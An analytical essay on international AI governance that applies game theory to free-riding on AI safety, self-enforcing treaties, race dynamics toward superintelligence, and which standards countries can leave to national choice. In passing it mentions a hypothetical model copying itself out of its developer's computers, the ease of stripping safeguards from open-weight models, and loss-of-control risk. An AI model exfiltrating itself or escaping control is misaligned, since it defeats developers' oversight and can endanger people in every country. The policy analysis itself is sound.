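| Technical compatibility | Mostly for countries that adopt the same standard | Value grows with the number of users | Whose standard to adopt |

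Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. AI Impacts treats it as a best-shot good, which is right for discovery, because only one team needs to find a method. But a method protects people only if developers use it, and a dangerous system built without it could still harm everyone. In this respect, alignment is more like the whole campaign against smallpox than the invention of a vaccine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, which supports this view.

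Openly released models have large spillovers because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The Singapore Consensus puts these models between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed ones. Their safeguards are relatively easy to remove, and nobody can recall the copies. If two countries forbid the release of a model that could help someone make a pathogen and a third allows it, criminals in all three can use it. Protection in every country therefore depends on the laxest of the few countries able to build such a model. Strict rules in the other two may still delay the first release.

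Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after an open model is released, so a rule requiring it should protect people abroad better than a rule requiring models to refuse harmful requests. However, open models are useful for research, and people everywhere can adapt them to their own needs. A country that restricts open models protects people abroad from misuse but also denies them these benefits, and people may reasonably disagree about which effect is larger.

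*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that extend beyond any single country. Biological misuse is the clearer case. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, but a customer turned away in one country can try a company in another, so the least careful supplier largely determines how well the checks work. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good because a pathogen released in one country puts all the others at risk.

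Protection against cyberattacks is more mixed. An attack tool can cross borders as easily as an open model. But a country that secures its own hospitals protects their patients even if its neighbours do nothing, and much of the benefit stays in that country. Repairs to shared software can help other countries too, because one team can publish a repair for everyone to install. According to the Singapore Consensus, new AI abilities have increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Whether this makes other countries safer depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair.

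Disease outbreaks show why incident reporting matters to other countries. When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and other countries lost time they could have used to protect themselves. China had no legal duty to report it, Barrett writes, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A report about an AI failure could likewise warn developers in other countries before they repeat it. The benefit depends mostly on how much all countries report in total, although a single missing report can occasionally matter more than all the others.

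The organisation that reports a failure bears the burden and the embarrassment, while the benefits spread widely. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes preparation for AI emergencies as a public good for a similar reason. Health authorities have deadlines for raising an alarm, and nuclear authorities have a common vocabulary for classifying accidents. The boundaries between AI incidents are less clear. For example, it is unclear how serious it would be if a model copied itself out of its developer's computers but then failed to improve itself. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an incident, which the new American–Chinese channel still lacks. Because that channel carries alerts between only two governments, it could turn this public good into a club good.

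### Which standards mainly protect people at home?

If Brazil stops companies from training AI models on medical records without consent, the rule protects Brazilian patients but does little for patients in Japan. Rules against biased hiring tools likewise protect people who apply for jobs where the rules are in force. Other countries may benefit somewhat if a company finds it cheaper to sell one version of its product everywhere, but they cannot rely on this.

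Exported products make this classification less certain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they were built, and the harm may occur there. Suppose an American company sells biased hiring software to employers in Brazil. A US law that binds employers would not protect Brazilian applicants, but one that binds developers could. A lack of US rules for developers would then harm Brazilians, much as a factory's smoke harms people across a border.

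But Brazil can test the software or ban its use, and so protect its applicants whatever the United States does. It could not stop smoke or a pathogen with a ban. Bias and privacy therefore stay low in the table even though the products cross borders. The argument is weaker for a country that lacks the experts to test what it imports, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts uneven regulatory capacity among the international problems of AI governance.

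Facial recognition mainly affects the people in front of the cameras. If one country forbids its police to use it on crowds, police in other countries can still do so. Some effects directly cross borders, since cameras also record foreign visitors and companies sell the technology abroad. The larger dispute is whether protecting human rights anywhere benefits people everywhere. Barrett argued in his book *Why Cooperate?* that it does, because people sympathise with victims in other countries.

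The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) rejects this argument in a review of the book. If the harm to outsiders comes from knowing about abuses, he replies, then covering up a massacre would also supply the public good, perhaps more easily than preventing it. People also disagree about which practices violate human rights, so a ban that one person values may seem harmful to another. The abuses are still unacceptable, but a global rule against mass facial recognition needs a different justification, such as the rights of the people under surveillance.

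Protection of human autonomy also often stops at the border, because a government can protect its own citizens' autonomy while the government next door violates that of its people. This is a problem for a proposal from a workshop that Blomquist and colleagues held in December 2024, where participants suggested human autonomy as a global public good on the grounds that nobody can shut others out of its protection. Most ethical standards are limited in the same way, which strengthens the case for leaving them to each country.

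Countries benefit from technical compatibility when they make the same choice, so it fits none of the four ways of combining efforts. Barrett compares this to choosing which side of the road to drive on. Gibraltar switched to the right in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic to and from Spain, and nobody had to threaten it with a penalty. An AI example is C2PA, a specification for attaching a tamper-resistant record of origin to images and other media. A record created in Japan is useful in Kenya only if software there can read it. A country that ignores the common format therefore has little to free-ride on, although incompatible standards can divide markets and make safety measures less effective for everyone.

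Countries may still disagree about which format to share. Bucknall and colleagues point out that governments and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests. According to Barrett, Europe and North America adopted different television standards because a separate format has fewer competitors, despite its smaller market. A government could similarly reject a common AI format to protect its own companies' profits, even if it has no objection to how the format works.

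## When does a country gain by leaving safety to others?

Suppose ten countries can each pay 1 to make AI safer, perhaps by testing models and publishing the results. Each payment gives every country, including the one that pays, a benefit of 0.3, so the ten countries gain 3 in total. The table shows each country's total benefit minus its own payment.

| Number of countries that pay | Each country that pays | Each country that does not |
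|---|---|---|
| Ten | 2 | – |
| Nine | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Four | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| One | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| None | – | 0 |

A country that pays gets back only 0.3 of the 1 it spends, so paying leaves it 0.7 worse off whatever the other nine do. If it doesn't pay, it gets 2.7 instead of 2 when the other nine pay, and 0 instead of −0.7 when none of them do. As in the street-light problem, all ten countries can reason this way and end up with 0, although each would have had 2 if all had paid.

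A country sometimes does better by paying for safety itself. If a payment brought the payer itself a benefit of 1.2, the payer would go ahead even if nobody else did. A country with a great deal to lose from an AI accident might be in that position, and the other nine could then free-ride on it. Countries are most tempted to leave safety to others when the benefits of a standard mostly go abroad.

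### Agreements that hold without enforcement

Countries can try to escape this result with a treaty, but nobody can force them to join one. Nobody can reliably force them to comply after joining, either (Barrett, 1999, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*). A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Kolstad (2003) proves in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that only one size of agreement passes both tests in a game like this. That size is the cost of a payment divided by the payer's own benefit, rounded up to the next whole number. Here 1 divided by 0.3 is 3.33, so the agreement has four members.

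Kolstad assumes that countries first decide whether to join and that the members then decide together whether to pay. With four members, each gets 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one leaves, the other three would get back only 0.9 for each payment of 1, so they stop paying, and the country that left gets 0 instead of the 0.2 it would get by staying. An outsider that joined the four would get 0.5 instead of 1.2, so it stays out.

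An agreement of five countries is unstable because a member that leaves raises its own gain from 0.5 to 1.2, knowing that the other four will continue because they still gain 0.2 each. In a four-member agreement, each country stays only because its exit would end the agreement. Each of the six outsiders gains six times as much as each member, so every country would rather be an outsider, and the theory doesn't determine which four must join.

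The agreement produces a total gain of 8, compared with 20 if every country contributed. The next table shows what happens when safety is worth less or more.

| Benefit to each country from one payment | Members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all ten pay | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 50 | 20% |

When safety is worth more, fewer countries need to contribute for contributing to be worthwhile, so more of them can stay out. The agreement then fails to deliver most of what countries could have gained. Kolstad calls a version of this result well known but depressing, and Barrett likewise finds that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains. He argues this is because larger gains require stiffer penalties against free-riders, which countries often wouldn't carry out because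 they would hurt themselves too.

The shortfall grows with the number of countries. With 100 countries and a benefit of 0.3 each, the agreement would still have four members and achieve only 4% of the possible gain. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, similarly found, using two other models, that treaties do little when many countries share a resource.

These results depend on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. Suppose all ten countries sign a treaty that becomes void if anyone quits. A country that quits then gets 0 instead of 2.7, so all ten stay. Kolstad doubts that countries would believe such a threat. The other nine could continue without the quitter and get 1.7 each, which they would lose by voiding the treaty.

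He also describes a less extreme assumption, in which countries look ahead to how others would respond to an exit. In the ten-country example, this allows an agreement of eight as well as one of four. Each of the eight members gets 1.4. If one leaves, the remaining seven get 1.1 each, less than the 1.2 a country gets outside an agreement of four, so members keep leaving until four remain. The first country to leave ends up with 1.2 instead of 1.4, so it would have done better to stay. Larger agreements are therefore possible if governments are far-sighted and trust each other to be far-sighted too.

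Because countries deal with each other repeatedly, patient ones can in theory sustain full cooperation by threatening to punish cheaters later. Barrett objects that governments renegotiate their treaties, and that once a country has cheated, the others may prefer a new deal to a punishment that also harms them. Two countries can still sustain full cooperation when renegotiation is possible, but three or more may not be able to. A safety agreement that needed only the United States and China might therefore be much easier to sustain than one that needed every country.

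Countries can free-ride even when all of them have joined a treaty. Barrett explains that countries negotiating by consensus can get everyone to join by asking very little of each. Every member then free-rides by doing too little. The unanimous support for UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is therefore weak evidence about whether countries free-ride.

### When every contribution is needed

Countries have no reason to free-ride if one refusal ruins the result for everyone. Suppose paying costs each of the ten countries 1, and each gets a benefit of 3 if all ten pay and nothing otherwise. If the other nine pay, the tenth gets 2 by paying and 0 by refusing, so it pays. But if any other country refuses, paying loses 1. The two stable outcomes are that everyone pays or that no one does. Each country wants to match the others, so its main problem is finding out what they will do.

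When safety depends on the country that does the least, it is a weakest-link good, like the eradication of a disease. Economists call this kind of problem a coordination game. Barrett (2013) shows in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that the threat of a catastrophe can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination game if countries know exactly how much effort would prevent it and if preventing it is worth far more than it costs.

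In an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, each of six players received €40. Over ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund without talking to each other. If the fund reached €120, they kept the rest of their money. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing everything. Each player would keep €20 if all six gave €2 every round, but only €4 on average if nobody gave anything. Even so, five of the ten groups failed to reach the target.

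Barrett thinks a treaty would have solved their problem. If one of six countries withdrew, the other five would cut their total contribution to €84, and the sixth would have to decide whether to pay the missing €36. If it paid, it would keep €4, compared with €20 inside the treaty, so it would have no reason to withdraw.

This solution normally fails if nobody knows where the threshold is. Each extra euro then only slightly reduces the chance of catastrophe, so countries again have an incentive to free-ride. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters much less. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which people were unlikely to cooperate when the threshold was uncertain. AI probably resembles the uncertain case, since nobody can say how much testing or research would be enough to prevent a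 loss of control.

In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) apply a threshold model to ethical norms for AI. They imagine 100 researchers working in small groups, each of whom can either give something up to follow a norm or ignore it. Everyone in a group risks losing part of what they have unless enough members follow the norm. Researchers tend to copy whoever is doing better.

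Suppose a group of four will lose half its wealth on average unless at least two members cooperate. Each member starts with 1, and cooperating costs 0.1. If exactly one other member cooperates, a member who joins in ends up with 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. If two others already cooperate, the member does better to keep the full 1, and if none do, one contribution achieves nothing. Cooperating therefore makes sense only for a member whose choice is likely to be decisive, which is also why the four-country agreement holds.

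LaCroix and Mohseni find that small groups cooperate more, because one member's choice rarely decides the outcome in a large group. Cooperation also becomes more likely when members have to give up less and when they see a higher risk of failure. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend starting with a few modest policies, and they suggest that UNESCO let individual countries fill in the details of its recommendation.

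Their advice about small groups may not carry over to catastrophic risks. In their model, a group can succeed even if all the others fail, and its success then spreads by imitation. But if an uncontrolled AI system would harm every country, all countries belong to one large group, and dividing them into smaller ones on paper doesn't make any of them safe. The advice fits most ethical standards better, because these mainly protect people in the country that adopts them.

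### How racing differs from free-riding

A free-rider wants other countries to be safe and need not be their rival. None of the ten countries minds if the others do well, and each would be glad if the others paid more. In a race, by contrast, a country fears that safety measures will make it lose the lead.

A free-rider and a racer might both skip the same safety test, but they would respond differently to changes in their situation. A free-rider would pay if somebody refunded 0.8 of its payment, because it would then gain 0.1. A refund is little use to a racer that has lost six months to its rival. A racer with a long lead has time to be careful, while a free-rider is tempted whether it is ahead or behind. A government can have both motives at once.

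Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, draw a similar contrast between AI and climate change. In climate models, countries are unwilling to make sacrifices for a shared goal, whereas in a technology race, the winner gains a large advantage over everyone else. The paper models two developers that choose between safe and unsafe work over many rounds. Unsafe work is cheaper and faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains.

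If unsafe work is twice as fast and the prize is large, their formulas show private and common interests conflicting when the risk of disaster is between 50% and about 83%. In that range, both developers would do better on average if both were safe, but they end up choosing unsafe work. Above it, they choose safety because the risk is too high for either of them. Below it, both do better by being unsafe, but this result depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it, which fits a faulty product better than a catastrophe.

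A strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move often sustains cooperation when people play a game repeatedly. Han and colleagues find that it doesn't help in their race model. This is probably because a developer that starts out unsafe can win the prize before retaliation does it much harm.

### How dangerous is a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the usual starting point for models of AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

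Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to 1 in the first three rows. In the last row they range from 0 to 2, which makes capability matter more relative to skipping precautions.

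| Race | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, skill matters more | 0% | 33% | 42% |

These percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. More teams usually make a race more dangerous, and less enmity always makes it safer or leaves the danger unchanged. More surprisingly, the race is safer when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, because they all choose the same moderate level of safety. If they know everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions just enough to make it pointless for the second team to try to catch up. When the two are close in capability, the leader cuts them almost to nothing.

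This is a problem for proposals to build trust by sharing information, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Openness about capabilities may help governments reach an agreement, but without one it can make the race closer and more dangerous.

The teams in this model cut corners on safety only because they want to beat each other, so if enmity is 0, every team chooses full safety. The ten countries in the free-riding game have no rivals and still don't contribute. Better relations between governments could therefore end a race without reducing free-riding.

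### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. They study two states that can either race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant tasks, or pause to make it as safe as possible. Critics of a pause, such as the American Enterprise Institute, argue that a country that pauses alone gives the lead to its rival.

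Four variables determine what each state does:

- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares the harm of a catastrophe with the value of winning safely. If C is 5, the catastrophe is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
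- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. When σ is low, a small lead almost guarantees victory.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. The next table uses their formulas to show the average result for one of two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1.

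| What the states do | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, for example, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time. A win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.7 on average, and a safe loss is worth nothing, so the state's average result is 0.82 × 0.7 = 0.57.

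When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. When C is 5, a state does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0.50 against 0.08), but by racing if its rival races (−0.33 against −0.43). Each would pause if it were sure the other would too, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

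Under the formulas, two equal states in the race face a prisoner's dilemma if C is below about 1.6 and a problem of trust if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, both states pause without needing assurance. Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony.

The trust required falls as C rises. If C is 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will do the same. If C is 5, it needs to be only about 20% sure. A government that fears a catastrophe more can therefore accept a less reliable partner, as long as the partner fears it too.

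The fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The rival races either way, because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of winning, so it poses the greater danger.

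A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, equal states face a prisoner's dilemma only when C is below 0.8, and both pause without assurance when C is above 5.9. If W is 0, neither state has a reason to race. Greater doubt about the technology can also make a pause easier, because a state then gains less advantage by neglecting safety.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) reaches much the same conditions without a formal model. It is about companies, but most of its five factors match a row of the table. Cooperation is more likely when both sides gain a lot from it, when a side that cuts corners alone gains little, when a side that holds back alone loses little, when both lose a lot if neither holds back, and when the sides trust each other.

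The 15% figure is an assumption based on surveys in which researchers' answers varied widely. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of researchers in one survey saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. The figure affects the model in two ways, because a riskier race is also a faster one. With a risk of 5%, the problem is one of trust only when C is between about 2.9 and 5.2, but with a risk of 30%, the range widens to between about 0.6 and 21. A higher risk makes a joint pause more attractive but also gives a state more to fear from pausing alone.

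The assumption that a pause removes all risk is generous too. In this model, two states that pause still end up with a safe superintelligence and a winner, but a real pause might produce neither. Two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The formulas don't depend on this affiliation, but it is a reason to look carefully at the numbers they chose.

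Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom Roussel and colleagues cite, also argue that the race is a problem of trust. They say a race makes war between great powers and loss of control so likely that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. A 2026 RAND model by Lisa Abraham and colleagues tries to cover both possibilities by including beliefs about costs and timing, and the returns that states earn from AI along the way. The disagreement is mostly about the size of C and W, which nobody can measure directly.

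### Do the models' assumptions hold?

Modelling the race with two players is a reasonable simplification, which Roussel and colleagues defend by pointing to the concentration of computing power and talent. But it leaves out countries that can't race because they have no advanced AI companies, and these countries can still decline to pay for safety research or incident reporting. The leading powers could be racing while many other countries free-ride, and none of the models discussed here describes both.

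Barrett considers it a gross error to treat problems of this kind as if they involved only two countries. His objection applies more to shared costs than to the race for superintelligence, but it will apply to the race as well if more countries become able to join.

The race models also assume a finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. Askell and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the benefit of being first. AI development may also be a race with no end, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead. They would still have a reason to hurry, particularly if the gap between them were small, but losing the lead for a few months would matter less than in a race for a single prize.

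*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) provides some evidence on how people behave in such a race. Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants act as the American and Chinese governments and as leading technology companies. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, so there were several winners. The side that fell behind often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system, so one side's loss was dangerous for everyone.

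The game also casts doubt on whether a state acts as one player. Companies usually sided with their own governments, but they often stressed safety to those governments while giving it low priority internally. American elections disrupted long-term plans, while the Chinese side was generally more consistent. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, for example by nationalising companies. Even after agreeing to slow down, players struggled to trust each other, and deception was common.

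This evidence is limited because it consists of what three facilitators remember from the sessions. They designed the game to resemble a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The internal divisions are more informative, because Roussel and colleagues also list domestic politics as missing from their model. A president facing an election may prefer a visible lead now to a safer result ten years later, even if the country as a whole would not.

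Governments also don't know their payoffs, and Kolstad shows how this changes the free-riding game. Suppose each payment is equally likely to give every country 0.15 or 0.45. If countries learn the benefit before they join, seven join when it is 0.15 and three when it is 0.45, for an average of five. If they never learn it, they act on the average benefit of 0.3 and four join. If they learn it after joining but before paying, only three join, because a member of any larger agreement can leave and still count on the others to pay if the benefit turns out to be high. Scientific reports on AI risk could therefore make cooperation easier or harder, depending on when countries expect to learn from them.

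In the race, governments' decisions depend on how bad they believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse and that a pause is becoming more realistic. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they are weak evidence of what governments would sacrifice, because attending a summit or founding an institute is much easier than giving up a lead.

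The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts C at 5 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried government races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would pause alongside a like-minded rival, but against this one it does slightly better by racing (a payoff of −0.33) than by pausing (−0.43). Both therefore race, and more trust would not change that unless the less worried government also came to see the danger as greater.

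## When is refusing a common standard a real difference in preferences?

In the ten-country free-riding game, every country valued safety equally, so different preferences could not explain why any of them stayed out. Economists who study federations start instead from cases where people in different places want different things.

### Spillovers against local preferences

Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, considers which services a national government should provide and which it should leave to local ones. Suppose one town wants a large park and the next would rather have low taxes. Both get what they want if each town decides for itself, but if the national government decides, both will probably get the same medium-sized park. Oates says this is because a national government seldom knows what people want in each place, and because political pressure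 for equal treatment makes it hard to give one town more than another.

Local choice works badly when people can also enjoy the next town's park, because a town that counts only the benefit to its own residents will build too small a park. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, describe a remedy that leaves the choice with the towns. The national government pays part of the cost, and a larger part if outsiders benefit more. Without such grants, the harm from giving everyone the same park has to be weighed against the harm from parks that are too small. Agrawal and colleagues report a model by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in which local choice is better if spillovers are weak and national choice is better if they are strong. With no spillovers, local choice is preferable, a result that *Optimal fiscal federalism* calls Oates's decentralisation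 theorem.

By this reasoning, countries should keep their own rules on software used in hiring but share a rule on AI models that could help someone make a pathogen, even if they disagree strongly about how strict that rule should be.

Oates also doubts that governments left to themselves will undercut one another. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states. A handful of studies looked for a race to the bottom, and none found that states had spent less on controlling pollution or that the environment had got worse, so different standards do not prove that there is a race. But the episode is weak evidence about AI, because no American state could take the lead in a powerful technology by polluting more.

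Oates wrote mainly about countries whose national government can impose its choice, whereas a common AI standard covers only the countries that agree to it.

### Who joins a common standard?

In 2005, Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions*, applied Oates's trade-off to countries that can choose whether to join. In their model, the well-being of country i is

U_i = y − g_i + α_i H(g_i + β Σ g_j)

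Here y is the country's income and g_i is its effort, meaning its spending on a public good. Σ g_j is the total effort of the other members, and β, between 0 and 1, is the share of that effort that spills over to country i. H turns effort into benefit, and each extra unit of effort adds less benefit than the one before. α_i is the value country i puts on the benefit. For an AI standard, g could be how much effort a country puts into its rules, and α how much it cares about what the rules protect.

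All members must make the same level of effort, which they choose by majority vote. The median country gets the level it likes best, because as many members want less as want more.

Suppose a relaxed country has an α of 1, a moderate one has an α of 2 and a cautious one has an α of 4. The results below use the natural logarithm (ln) for H and omit y, which is the same whatever a country decides. They can be negative, but only the differences between them matter. On its own, each country chooses an effort equal to its α, so the relaxed country gets −1 + ln 1 = −1. If all three join together, the common level is 2, the moderate country's favourite. With a spillover of 0.1, the relaxed country then spends 2 and benefits from 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, so it gets −2 + ln 2.4 = −1.125.

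| What the relaxed country does | Spillover of 0.1 | Spillover of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Joins | −1.125 | −0.614 |
| Stays out and loses the benefit | −1 | −1 |
| Stays out and keeps the benefit | −0.6 | 0.693 |

The bottom row assumes that the other two countries keep to 2. With a spillover of 0.1, the relaxed country receives 0.4 from them and adds 0.6 of its own. With a spillover of 0.5, it receives 2, which is already more than it would provide on its own, so it makes no effort.

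If it can keep the benefit of the others' efforts, the relaxed country stays out whether the spillover is 0.1 or 0.5, and an outside observer would see the same refusal. The reason for the refusal depends on whether the country would join if staying out meant losing that benefit. With a spillover of 0.1, it would still stay out, because joining gives it −1.125 and staying out gives it −1, so it disagrees with the standard. With a spillover of 0.5, it would join, because joining gives it −0.614, so it is free-riding when it stays out and keeps the benefit. The reason changes from disagreement to free-riding at a spillover of about 0.18.

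The relaxed country has the same preferences in both cases. A government can therefore sincerely want a weaker standard and still be free-riding, and evidence that its people care less about safety does not rule this out. A real disagreement can also come with a little free-riding. Even with a spillover of 0.1, the relaxed country cuts its effort from 1 to 0.6 because it benefits from other countries' efforts.

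The example also reproduces Oates's trade-off. With a spillover of 0.1, the relaxed country gains 0.52 by staying out and the other two lose 0.36 between them, so the three are better off in total. With a spillover of 0.5, it gains 1.31 and the others lose 1.73, so the three are worse off in total.

A country can also refuse because it finds the common standard too weak. With a spillover of 0.1, the cautious country would get 1.502 by joining and 1.545 alone. If outsiders lose the benefit, both the relaxed and the cautious country stay out at a spillover of 0.1, but all three countries join at 0.5. Alesina and colleagues prove more generally that members have similar preferences, clustered around those of the median country, and that larger spillovers never make the union smaller.

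### Where the test works

The published model assumes that outsiders get no spillovers, so no country can free-ride by staying out and every refusal reflects a difference in preferences. The table's bottom row drops that assumption. Alesina and colleagues call it a simplification that they could relax without changing their results in any essential way, but that is hard to accept for a global public good. With a spillover of 0.5, even the moderate country, which gets exactly the common level it wants, would do better outside (1.386) than inside (0.773) if the others stayed at the common level of 2 and it still received their spillovers.

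The assumption fits club goods much better. *The Political Economy of International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2001), an earlier version of the work, gives a common currency and a free trade area as examples. A country outside either one misses most of the benefits that members get.

Club goods also offer a rough way to apply the test to real governments. The members of an agreement can share testing methods and incident reports only with each other, whereas they cannot exclude one country from a lower risk of catastrophe. A government that wants the methods and reports but still refuses to join probably objects to the standard itself. One that refused while the reports were public and joins once only members can see them was probably free-riding. However, a government may also refuse because it thinks the reports are worth little or fears that members will spy on its companies.

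Withholding a benefit is also less harsh than the fine in the street-light example. The fine could make a neighbour pay for a light she didn't want, whereas a country that loses only the benefit of an agreement is no worse off than it would be alone.

### Why longer lists attract fewer countries

Governments often negotiate over several standards at once. Suppose the three countries are considering one safety standard with a spillover of 0.5 and four ethical standards with a spillover of 0.1 each, and outsiders get nothing. The relaxed country gains 0.386 by joining the safety standard but loses about 0.125 on each ethical one. It would join the safety standard alone, but joining all five would leave it about 0.11 worse off.

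The other two countries could promise to leave the ethical standards out, but the relaxed country has reason to doubt them. The moderate country gains 0.365 from each ethical standard, so it will want to add all four once the union exists. Alesina and colleagues call this a time-inconsistency problem, in which countries don't join because they expect the union to extend its powers later.

A binding commitment made in advance solves the problem. If the three countries first vote on which standards to share, the relaxed country votes against sharing the ethical ones because they are too strict, and the cautious country votes against sharing them because they are too weak. All three countries then remain members and share only the safety standard. Alesina and colleagues prove that a union that commits to a limited set of policies is at least as large as one that leaves its powers open, and that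 a majority of its members prefer the commitment. This is an argument for keeping treaties to a narrow core.

The example assumes that a country relaxed about safety is equally relaxed about privacy and fairness, which may well be false. The 2001 version also considers countries whose preferences vary from one policy to the next. If two policies have the same spillovers and the median country's preferences are the same for both, more countries will join a union that shares the policy they disagree about less.

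### Values, income, beliefs and industry

The test can show that a country disagrees with a standard, but not why. A country's low α could reflect its people's values, its income, its beliefs about risk or its position in the AI industry.

The most familiar explanation for refusing a common standard is a difference in values. Coeckelbergh (2025) gives the example of Europe valuing individual privacy and East Asia valuing collective harmony. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) warns that claims about how such differences affect views of AI often lack evidence, and that "Eastern" and "Western" each cover many philosophical traditions. Surveys of what people want are a better guide to their preferences than their region's reputation.

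Differences in income can look like differences in values. Suppose a poor country has an α of 2, like the moderate country, but each unit of effort costs it twice as much because it has few trained inspectors. Its result is −2g + 2 ln(total benefit), exactly double the relaxed country's −g + ln(total benefit), so the two countries make the same choices. A subsidy would not help tell the two countries apart, because either one would act like the moderate country if someone paid half its costs.

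International law makes some allowance for states with limited means. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) explains that poorer states cannot provide as much health care or social security as richer ones, and that lawyers increasingly tie a state's duties to what it can do. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot afford to audit every AI system may still accept the principle behind the audits.

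Lower income can also make a country want more common effort. In part of their 2001 model, Alesina and colleagues give countries the same preferences but different productivity, and the union funds the public good with an income tax at a single rate. Poorer countries then want more of the public good because richer ones pay most of the cost. A poor country might therefore refuse a safety standard that it has to pay for itself but support the same standard if members share the cost.

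Countries with the same preferences can still disagree about a standard because their beliefs differ. Rodrik separates countries' preferences from their perceptions of how the world works. Suppose two governments both value avoiding an AI disaster at 20 units, but one thinks a standard would prevent a 5% risk and the other thinks it would prevent a 20% risk. Multiplying the value by the risk gives an α of 1 for the first country and 4 for the second, even though they care equally. New evidence could bring these two governments closer to agreement, but it would do little for governments that agree about the risk but differ in how much they care about it.

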